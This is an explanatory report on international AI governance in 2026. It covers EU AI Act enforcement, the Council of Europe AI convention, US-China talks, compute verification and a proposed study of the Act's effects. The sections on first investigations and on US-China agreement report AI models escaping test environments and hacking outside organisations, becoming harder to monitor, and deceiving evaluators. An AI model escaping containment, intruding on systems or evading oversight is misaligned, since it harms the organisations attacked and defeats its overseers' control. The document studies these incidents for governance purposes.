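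The Act places heavier duties on developers of the most capable models because of what it calls systemic risk. It presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model for weaknesses (partly by attacking it), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. Developers who release a model under an open licence still have these duties, as the news site Arab48 explained in October 2026.

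A code of practice that independent experts wrote in 2025 sets out how to meet the requirements. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show another way that it obeys the law. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral. Meta refused in July 2025, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The European Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed.

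The Commission had no power to enforce these duties for the first year. It gained that power on 2 August 2026 and exercises it through its AI Office. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office can demand documents, get access to a model to test it, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines. It can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

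The two limits on fines are equal for a company with an annual turnover of €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. Losing access to the market could cost that company more. If it earned a fifth of its revenue in the Union, withdrawing all its models would cost it €4 billion a year in sales.

The Commission can impose these fines itself, although a company can challenge them in the Union's Court of Justice. No member government can veto the fines, so they avoid the main weakness of the Article 7 procedure against Hungary and Poland. However, President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, and a large fine could lead to a wider dispute with the United States.

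### How much the AI Office can check

The office relies heavily on what companies tell it about themselves. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which three campaign and research groups urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, such as how much computing power they used and how their models performed in tests. A developer that understates its computing power might avoid the heavier duties.

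The EU AI Office may also have too few staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the letter, that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate. The report recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain wants stricter enforcement, so it has a reason to stress the shortage, but testing a frontier model does require scarce skills and expensive computers.

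The AI Office has sources besides the companies' own reports. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* mentions a complaints tool, a whistleblower tool, and a channel for companies that build products on someone else's model. A panel of 60 scientists also advises the Commission. An employee who knows that a developer hid a failed test could give the office more useful information than another form completed by the developer.

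The Commission says it prefers to start with private "technical compliance dialogues" with developers and will use its formal powers where these are not enough. This sequence fits Chayes and Chayes's approach, since it treats a breach first as a problem to solve. The fines give companies a reason to take the talks seriously.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

The Union amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under the amendments, the Commission's powers over general-purpose models still apply from August, but much of the rest of the Act is postponed.

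The largest delay affects "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for most of these systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Companies that prepared for the original August 2026 date gained little from being early, and others may now expect further delays.

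The law became stricter in other respects. The AI Office now has sole responsibility for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). A company therefore answers to one regulator for both its model and, for example, a chatbot built on that model.

Since 2 December 2026, the amendments have also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports a maximum fine of €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, more than twice the limit for breaches of the rules on general-purpose models. National authorities and the AI Office share enforcement, and individuals can complain or go to court.

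### The first investigations

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) gives 29 August and distinguishes two sets of requests.

One set of requests went to developers, including some of the most advanced, and covered security, outside testing and how they monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training material nor taken part in the Commission's informal talks. Arab48 reports that Chinese companies were among those contacted. A request does not mean that a company has broken the law, but companies can be fined for giving false or misleading information in reply.

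In July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its model Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026), a testing partner had misconfigured Anthropic's tests, giving Claude access to the real internet instead of a simulation.

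In October the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The companies replied on 24 November.

The Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. By early December, the Commission had not fined either company.

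It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. It has exemptions for research, and some lawyers argue that it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules would not apply during testing but would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market. On that reading, the AI Office could act after such an escape but could not enforce safeguards during the test.

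The Commission could also rely on Article 55 of the Act, which requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce risks from development as well as from use. The escapes could then count as a failure of risk assessment even if the tests themselves were exempt research. Judges may have to decide between these readings, and their decision would affect how much of a developer's internal work the Union can supervise.

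### A European convention with members elsewhere

The Council of Europe's AI convention requires its parties to ensure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It opened for signature on 5 September 2024 and is legally binding on those that ratify it.

The Council of Europe's AI convention is regional in origin, but countries outside Europe have also signed it. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in late October 2026: the European Union, 15 others from the Council of Europe's region, and Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Only the Union had ratified it, on 15 May 2026.

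To take effect, the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, followed by a waiting period of at least three months. The Union is not a member state, so its ratification counts only towards the total of five. Even if four more signatories, three of them member states, had ratified in the first days of December, the convention could not have taken effect before April 2027.

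The Council of the EU's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces the convention's text, which allows members of the Council of Europe and the states that helped draft it to sign. Once the convention is in force, the Council of Europe can invite other states to join, but only if every existing party agrees. This makes it closer to a treaty with restricted membership than to a universal one. China did not take part in the drafting, so any one party could keep it out.

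The convention's coverage of companies depends on each government's choices. Parties must apply it to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, they may either apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures". Norway has chosen the principles, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. The European Union has declared that it will apply the principles to companies through its AI Act.

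The convention does not cover defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemptions for most private companies and national security to limit the convention's effect. The convention's text supports that concern, although "exemption" is slightly too strong for companies, because governments must still address the risks companies create.

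Each party must report within two years of joining and periodically after that. The reports go to a Conference of the Parties, where governments discuss problems and can recommend how to interpret the convention. Each country must also have an independent body to oversee compliance at home, and people whose rights an AI system has affected must be able to complain to a national authority.

The AI convention has no committee of independent experts like the one for the UN Convention against Torture, and no international body that hears individual complaints. Governments settle disputes by negotiation. The conference can restrict the participation of a state expelled from the Council of Europe, but it cannot fine anyone. A party can leave on three months' notice.

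Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) suggests that so few have ratified because parliaments take time and some governments may be reluctant to let a conference develop shared expectations that later limit their choices, especially while competitors face no such limits. The lawyer Mujib Jimoh, whose work the article discusses, calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it has the form of a binding treaty but so far mainly lets governments express support for a principle. Signatories that have not ratified still have one legal duty, to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose.

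### Panels, questionnaires and talks

Universal arrangements for AI are weaker still. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI through resolution 79/325. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence on AI's risks and opportunities each year. Their reports may inform policy but may not prescribe it. The dialogue brings together governments and others, with meetings scheduled for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027.

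Neither body checks whether states or companies obey rules, and both deal only with non-military AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2. The United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, voted against, even though the process imposes no obligations.

The G7 chose to work through companies, adopting a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework for the code. Companies answer questions about, for example, how they identify risks, test models and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. The first 20 or so reports, from organisations including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, appeared that spring.

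Readers can compare the answers, and a company that publishes a false one risks its reputation. But the framework has no inspectors, and a developer with poor practices can choose not to take part. The OECD's role is much weaker than in its reviews of bribery laws.

The United States and China have kept their AI discussions bilateral. In September 2026 the US government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they saw a need for some "joint guardrails" but did not describe any. In its account, China referred to keeping AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

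US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in every military decision made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) reports that no written statement from the talks contained this promise. Without an agreed text, either government can later deny the promise, and nobody else can tell what would breach it.

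The European Union still hopes for a broader agreement, but none of the efforts towards one yet creates binding obligations. According to Uuk's summary of a *Financial Times* report, the Union renewed its efforts after the Democrats won both houses of the US Congress in November 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Union was pursuing the matter through the G7, the G20 and the UN. The open letter to EU leaders also backs a Canadian proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI.

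### Early signs of changed conduct

Most of the evidence shows what regulators have done or what companies have promised, and very little shows a change in how anyone builds or uses AI. The Commission says its talks with developers were meant to improve how they assess and reduce risks. The talks may well have done so, but they are private, and the Commission has an interest in reporting progress.

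Signatures on the code of practice are also weak evidence of changed conduct. Anthropic and OpenAI published policies for managing severe risks in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, more than a year before the code appeared. These companies would presumably have kept doing some of what the code requires without it. But the code did add duties, such as reporting to the AI Office on the risks of each of the most capable models.

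OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the code, so signing did not prevent serious failures such as the escapes. The code may still have had some effect, because nobody knows how many incidents there would have been without it. OpenAI's disclosure in July came before the Commission could fine anyone under these rules. If the two companies have since tightened their tests, the embarrassment of hacking other organisations was a strong reason to do so, whether or not the Commission asked questions.

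The missing summaries of training material may provide a better test. A year after the duty took effect, more than 30 companies had still not published one, although some of their older models may still have been within the grace period. If many publish soon after a formal request, the timing will suggest that the request prompted them. The evidence would be stronger if companies with little business in Europe responded less, because they have less to lose. However, publishing a summary is much easier than making a model safer.

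There is even less evidence about states. The convention is not in force, so no government has had to report under it. The Union adopted its AI Act before the convention opened for signature and now relies on that Act to implement the convention, so ratification required little change, at least for the Union.

Later changes elsewhere will be hard to attribute to the convention. Seven of the signatories, including Ukraine, Moldova and Albania, are candidates for EU membership and must adopt EU law to join. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein adopt much of the EU's market law without being members. If Moldova passes an AI law, its wish to join the EU will be a more likely cause than its signature on the convention.

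## Whether the findings carry over to frontier AI

Nobody can yet measure what the AI rules have changed, so forecasts have to draw on older regimes. The ones that changed conduct usually offered or withheld something that governments or companies wanted, covered the states that mattered most, and could find out what those states were doing. They also had years to work. AI is a harder case on most of these points. A country that holds back on AI may also fall behind a rival that doesn't, a problem that hardly arises with torture.

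### Finding a reward

In Kelley's cases, the prospect of joining the European Union led governments to pass laws they had not passed in response to persuasion alone. No organisation can offer the United States or China a comparable incentive. The closest substitutes are access to markets and computer chips.

Market access matters mainly to companies. A developer that earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU has good reason to obey EU law, but its home government may care more about staying ahead in AI. After meeting Xi Jinping in September 2026, President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

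Chips could give their suppliers more influence over governments, because very few companies can make the best ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a supply chain in which the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, Taiwan's TSMC produces almost all advanced processors, and three companies make the special memory that AI chips need. The EU can grant membership only once, but data centres need new chips every few years, so suppliers could keep attaching conditions. That might prevent the kind of backsliding that followed Hungary's accession.

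However, China may not want chips as a reward. The United States lets Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200 chip under licence. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that they have ordered few because China is building its own chip industry. If he is right, China would rather use worse chips for a while than depend on a rival. Chips are probably a better reward for countries such as India or the United Arab Emirates, which want to use advanced AI but don't lead in building it.

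### Who would have to belong

The leading developers are in the United States and China. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the rules in the 20 other jurisdictions that seemed important, including the EU. None of the 20 is home to a developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for California's 2025 law on frontier AI. Published outside estimates put France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere below that level.

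Only 22 per cent of the provisions found are in binding law. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions requires developers to evaluate their models. A club of such states might agree on strict rules fairly easily, because no company at home would have to change much. Perfect compliance would then be little evidence that the rules had changed anyone's conduct, just as it would be if a landlocked country banned whaling.

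A regime can change the conduct of outsiders, as the Financial Action Task Force did with its lists. But the Task Force's founders included the United States, whose banks did much of the enforcing, and the first members of the Montreal Protocol included the main producers of ozone-depleting chemicals. An AI regime without the United States or China would have to rely on developers' wish to sell to its members, and only the EU's market is clearly large enough to make losing access a serious threat.

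A regime that included both powers would cover nearly all frontier development, but its members could no longer be called like-minded. They would probably settle for weaker rules, so the trade-off between depth and participation would apply here too.

### What outsiders can verify

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits verification into checking that known data centres are doing what their owners declare and making sure that nobody has a large hidden one.

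Baker and his co-authors describe six methods for monitoring known data centres. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. Governments could start using these soon, though a determined state might silence or deceive its witnesses. The other three use security features inside chips, devices that record data passing between chips, and sensors that measure signs of activity such as power use. Engineers have not yet built or thoroughly tested many of these tools, and a cheat could probably get around them today.

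Two other works suggest ways to narrow that gap. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that inspectors with access to a data centre can often make up for missing technology. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic into and out of a data centre, without requiring rival states to trust the same processor. Neither method helps with undeclared data centres.

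Koopmanschap and Barten consider hidden sites the weakest point. They measure size in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. The table summarises what an outsider could see.

| Chips (H100 or equivalent) | Power | Visible signs |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling plant, unusual for a building this small |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling units like those on a hospital or supermarket |
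| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Almost none, since everything fits in a 12-metre container |

In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed every one below. Only four sites were that small, and intelligence agencies may do better. But owners who try to hide a site could make even 10,000 to 100,000 chips hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that roughly a million advanced chips may have no traceable owner. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, so a million could in principle train 10 to 100 such models at once.

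Better algorithms will make training sites harder to find. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today. In a little over four years at the slower rate, or less than 14 months at the faster one, it would take only 1,000 chips, which could be housed in a building that looks like a supermarket.

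Monitoring gets much harder once someone has trained a dangerous model. Nuclear inspectors can check for missing material by comparing what entered a plant with what left it, but copying a model leaves the original in place. The best freely downloadable models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a single drive, and a few chips can run a model that took thousands to train. Barnett therefore thinks states may never be able to prove to one another that they have deleted every copy.

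Even cooperative companies limit what others can learn. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had deep access to Anthropic when it assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but a rival government would be unlikely to accept a summary from an evaluator it hadn't chosen, with the key evidence removed.

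Verification also can't make up for a badly chosen rule. Baker and his co-authors note that inspectors might prove a model stayed below a computing limit without showing that it was safe. Similarly, compliance with the whaling quotas didn't show that whale stocks were safe.

### When restraint depends on a rival

If France stops its police from beating prisoners, it loses nothing when another country's police keep doing it. If the United States stops training more capable models and China secretly continues, the United States may lose a military and economic lead. Rules that limit AI development therefore have more in common with arms control than with human rights law.

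A simple calculation shows what this does to the demand for monitoring. Suppose that two rivals would each gain 10 units if both stopped a dangerous line of research, compared with racing each other. If one stops while the other secretly continues, the one that stopped loses 30. Let *q* be the chance that the rival cheats without detection, and assume that it otherwise complies. Stopping is then worthwhile only if

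10 × (1 − *q*) − 30 × *q* > 0,

which means that *q* must be below 25 per cent. A human rights committee can do some good even if it misses most abuses. Inspectors under this agreement would achieve nothing unless each side was at least 75 per cent confident in the other.

One advantage of reciprocity is that governments can answer secret AI development by resuming their own. Downs and his co-authors had this kind of penalty in mind for trade. This penalty deters cheating only if the other side can still catch up when it finds out, so slow detection weakens the penalty as well as the reassurance.

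Many AI rules depend much less on reciprocity. A company that reports an incident or lets outsiders test a finished model gives up some time and secrecy but can keep developing AI. The evidence from bribery reviews and human rights monitoring is more relevant to these rules than to a limit on training.

### Four years and thirteen doublings

Schimmelfennig and Scholtz compared the EU's offers to its neighbours with each country's democracy score four years later. AI can change a great deal in four years. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR report, estimate that the length of task AI models can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. Over four years, that would be

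48 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 13 doublings,

or an increase of about 8,000 times. The best public models can now do tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. If the rate held, by late 2030 they would be doing tasks that take one person more than a century of full-time work.

The rate may not hold, and it may not describe ordinary work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that its test tasks are much "cleaner" than real jobs, where people deal with colleagues and unclear goals. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026 its agents completed only 46 per cent of real research tasks of two to four hours, though this was twice the share in March. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from such figures that the gap between tests and real work is growing. But even if the true rate were half as fast, four years would bring an increase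 of about 100 times.

Some regimes may still be fast enough. Schimmelfennig and Scholtz studied whole political systems, while a company can change how it tests a model within weeks. Speed is a bigger problem for rules that many parliaments must ratify, and for fixed computing limits that better algorithms can make obsolete.

### Spreading rules through the European market

If developers follow the EU's rules everywhere, a regional regime could change conduct worldwide without a treaty. Legal scholars call this the Brussels effect. The best-known example is EU data protection law. Many companies and governments outside the Union adopted parts of it.

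Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, expected parts of the AI Act to spread in the same way. They argued that companies are most likely to follow EU rules elsewhere when

- the EU market is too large to abandon,
- its rules are stricter than those elsewhere,
- its regulators are competent,
- customers won't readily switch or stop buying when the rules raise costs, and
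- making a separate version for Europe is expensive.

The last condition may matter most for frontier AI. Suppose that following a European rule outside Europe would cost a developer 20 million dollars. If the rule affects how the developer trains a model, making a second version for other markets might cost 100 million, so the company would do better to sell the compliant model everywhere. If the rule only requires extra documents for European regulators, limiting that work to Europe might cost 1 million, and the rest of the world would gain little.

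The disagreement about the AI Act largely depends on which of these descriptions fits. Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, says developers can prepare their safety documents for Europe alone or in a form other regulators can also use. Schwab and her co-authors summarise his argument that AI compliance is easier to split by market than data protection was, because the same model can come with different paperwork. They also report a reply by Iradukunda, who points out that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself. Christoph accepts that frontier models may be an exception, so he and Iradukunda disagree less on this point than it first appears.

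The evidence so far shows more spread in documents than in conduct. Hajdari (2026), in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, reports on an analysis of 2,973 companies by the Thomson Reuters Foundation. It found that 47 per cent of the companies citing the Act in their disclosures had headquarters outside the EU. But only 13 per cent of the whole sample had a formal framework for governing AI, and 53 per cent of those cited the Act. That leaves

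2,973 × 0.13 × 0.53 × 0.47 ≈ 96

companies, or about 3 per cent of the sample. Many of them probably sell in Europe and so have to obey the Act anyway.

Other evidence is weaker still. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that only Mistral referred to the Act in its privacy documents, but companies wouldn't normally discuss model safety there. According to The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, some American companies have responded to EU technology rules by changing only their European services.

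Governments have been slow to copy the Act too. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* names Peru as the main country to have passed similar laws and lists only Canada and Brazil as drafting comparable ones. Schwab and her co-authors have since found demanding draft laws in Kenya and Nigeria. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, expects governments to borrow selectively from one another, partly because the Act leaves so much detail to be settled later.

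The European market gives the EU leverage only over companies that want to sell there, which is the main objection to relying on it. A developer could keep its most dangerous model out of Europe, or not sell it at all, and use it internally to build the next one. The EU can try to cover such risks through the models that the company does sell, but it has little leverage over a laboratory with no European customers. Market access therefore looks promising as a way to require tests, documents and incident reports, but much less so as a way to limit what anyone may build.

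### A club that controls trade

A club of countries could put more pressure on governments than the EU can alone. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests an International AI Organization that would certify countries whose laws and enforcement met common standards. The full 2023 report, *International Governance of Civilian AI*, explains that the organization would leave individual companies to their own regulators. Members would ban imports of goods containing AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling chips to those countries.

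The club would combine two methods that have worked elsewhere. Like the Montreal Protocol, it would increase the disadvantages of staying out as more countries joined. Like the Financial Action Task Force, it could start with a few powerful members and judge whether countries had passed laws and were enforcing them. It would not need agreement at the UN.

Some governments have already formed a group around the AI supply chain, the US-led Pax Silica, which began in December 2025. In November 2026, the United States and nine other members, including Japan, South Korea, India and the United Kingdom, signed a declaration to protect sensitive technology and infrastructure. According to *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026), they agreed to cooperate in enforcing each country's own controls. On the same day, the US government issued a rule to stop Chinese companies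 from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries.

Pax Silica shows that governments will coordinate on chips when they see a strategic advantage. But it is meant to protect its members' technology, and the declaration sets no common safety standard for their own developers. The Netherlands and Taiwan, home to ASML and TSMC respectively, are not among the ten signatories. China objected to "exclusive groupings" the next day.

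China is also the main problem for Trager and his co-authors' proposal. Banks in a small country have no good substitute for access to dollars, but China is trying to replace American chips, and a permanent ban gives it more reason to hurry. If the club admitted China to avoid this, China could bargain for weaker standards. The plan also leaves out military AI, where the rivalry is strongest, so a government might keep inspectors out of a laboratory by calling its work military.

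Import bans would also be hard to enforce. Customs officers can test a refrigerator for banned chemicals, but they can't easily tell which AI model helped design it. The threat of a ban would be more credible for online AI services and products that plainly run on a foreign model.

### A treaty open to every state

The best reason for a universal treaty is that dangerous AI could be built in one country and used in any other. An agreement with limited membership leaves countries outside it to which a developer can move its chips. A treaty that nearly every state had joined would leave fewer of them, and would give countries without large AI companies some say over risks they share.

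The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers a precedent, since almost every state accepts its rules even though members have unequal rights. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) mentions a proposal by Haydn Belfield for a similar treaty on advanced AI chips. Barnett describes a more detailed plan by Aaron Scher and others from 2025. States would

1. ban training runs above a set amount of computing,
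2. move all but small groups of AI chips into data centres that inspectors could monitor,
3. track new chips from the factory,
4. restrict research that would let people get around the limit, and
5. check one another's compliance.

The limits would be strict. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of such plans, Scher and his co-authors would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and monitor it above 10²². The ban would start at a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes a systemic risk. Barnett's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity. He doesn't claim that governments are ready for such limits, but he argues that they should keep the option open by tracking chips now, while most are still in a small number of large data centres.

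Even a treaty this intrusive would have gaps. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that monitoring known chips can't stop researchers from developing better algorithms in small secret data centres. Monitoring could still slow them down by keeping them from using those algorithms in the largest data centres.

The states that matter most are very unlikely to accept such a treaty soon. The United States voted against the membership of a UN scientific panel that can't even recommend policy. Bernauer and his co-authors found that precise targets discourage governments from joining environmental treaties, and a hard limit on computing is a precise target. Negotiators could get more signatures by dropping the limit and the inspections, but the pooled evidence on treaties without enforcement gives little reason to expect the weakened treaty to achieve much.

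Schwab and her co-authors cite a Chatham House analysis that expects meaningful global coordination only after a cross-border AI crisis, and then only where existing institutions can support it. If that is right, there is reason to prepare inspection methods and chip records in advance, even if nobody can get a treaty adopted yet.

### An agreement between Washington and Beijing

An agreement between two governments could cover nearly all frontier development without waiting for 190 others. Each has a capable intelligence service and can respond directly if the other cheats. Argentina and Brazil began inspecting each other's nuclear plants before either joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on nuclear weapons during the Cold War despite deep mistrust.

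The two governments also recognise some of the same dangers. In The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, the analyst Poe Zhao explains that China's latest guidance on AI safety mentions models that deceive their evaluators, escape test environments or improve themselves. American developers have raised similar concerns. The Chinese guidance isn't legally enforceable, but it gives officials on both sides something specific to discuss.

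An agreement to report incidents looks most achievable, since the US and China already plan a channel for it. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo said one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which of these to share.

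Neither the United States nor China has a complete system for overseeing AI companies. Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. The main federal agency that tests AI has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China's government has broad powers over companies, but it divides oversight among several ministries and has no central agency of specialists.

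The main objection to relying on a bilateral deal is that both governments want to win as well as be safe. Trump says the United States is at least a year ahead and doesn't want to open up its technology. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit may be close to the limit of what the relationship allows. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor their understanding on military AI. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis of verification also leaves out how the United States and China would check each other, which is the part this agreement would need most.

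A bilateral agreement could begin with warnings about incidents, which the two sides could share without either losing its lead. Limits on training would be much more valuable if AI is as dangerous as Barnett fears, but they would need inspections that neither government has offered to accept. Other countries would still matter, because developers there could copy a published model or hire the researchers who built it.

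### A study that researchers could begin now

Even without a treaty, researchers can learn whether binding rules change how companies build AI. They can compare companies' conduct before and after three dates in the AI Act: August 2025 for duties on new general-purpose models, August 2026 for enforcement and August 2027 for older models. METR mentions laws on frontier developers in New York and Illinois that would add further dates, and California has its own law.

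The study would compare developers before and after each date, using some that the law covers and others beyond its reach. It would also compare practices that the law requires with similar ones that it doesn't, much as Helfer and Voeten used policies that the Strasbourg court's rulings hadn't affected. Suppose that researchers found these shares of developers following each kind of practice:

| | Covered developers | Other developers | Difference in change |
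|---|---|---|---|
| Practices the law requires | 50% → 70% | 30% → 40% | +10 points |
| Similar practices it doesn't require | 40% → 55% | 30% → 40% | +5 points |

The covered developers were becoming more careful in general, by 5 points more than the others. Subtracting this leaves an estimated effect of

10 − 5 = 5 percentage points.

The researchers should publish their list of outcomes before they collect data. Useful outcomes include whether outsiders tested a model before release, how many days passed between an incident and its disclosure, and how often independent testers could get the released model to do something its developer forbids. The last is especially valuable because a company can't improve it just by writing a better document. Coders should score company documents without seeing the company's name or the date.

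Researchers could compare models trained with just above and just below 10²⁵ operations, where the heavier EU duties start. This would be better than comparing developers that signed the EU's code of practice with those that didn't, because companies chose whether to sign, and Meta has to obey the EU's AI Act although it refused. Models trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations would also help separate the EU's influence from California's, if their developers had no larger model that California's law covered.

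Companies may have changed their conduct before the law applied. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* found that, for most of the code's safety and security measures, at least five companies' documents already contained matching passages. A study of the law's effect should therefore focus on measures that few companies had adopted and collect records from well before 2025. It would still miss reforms that companies made because they expected the law.

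The timing of enforcement also makes its effect harder to measure. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack only weeks before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. OpenAI says its documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent between January and September, and that growth picked up markedly after it responded to the incident. In a simple before-and-after comparison, that response could look like an effect of EU enforcement. Comparing required practices with optional ones would help only if the incident affected both equally.

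There are also very few frontier developers. With seven covered by the law and three outside it, there are 120 ways to choose which three to call the outsiders, so a placebo test could produce a convincing result. With seven covered and only one outside, the outsider would show the largest difference by chance one time in eight. Finding true outsiders may be the hardest part, because almost every large developer wants European customers. If the outsiders follow the EU's rules anyway, the study will underestimate the law's effect, so researchers should separately check whether companies sell the same model with the same safeguards inside and outside Europe.

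Better reporting could also make covered companies look worse, as it may have done for governments that tortured. A company that has to report incidents will disclose more of them even if its models are getting safer. Researchers should therefore keep separate counts of the incidents that outsiders discovered and those that companies reported. They have about eight months before the August 2027 deadline to publish a plan and record how the older models behave, before companies make those models comply or withdraw them from sale.
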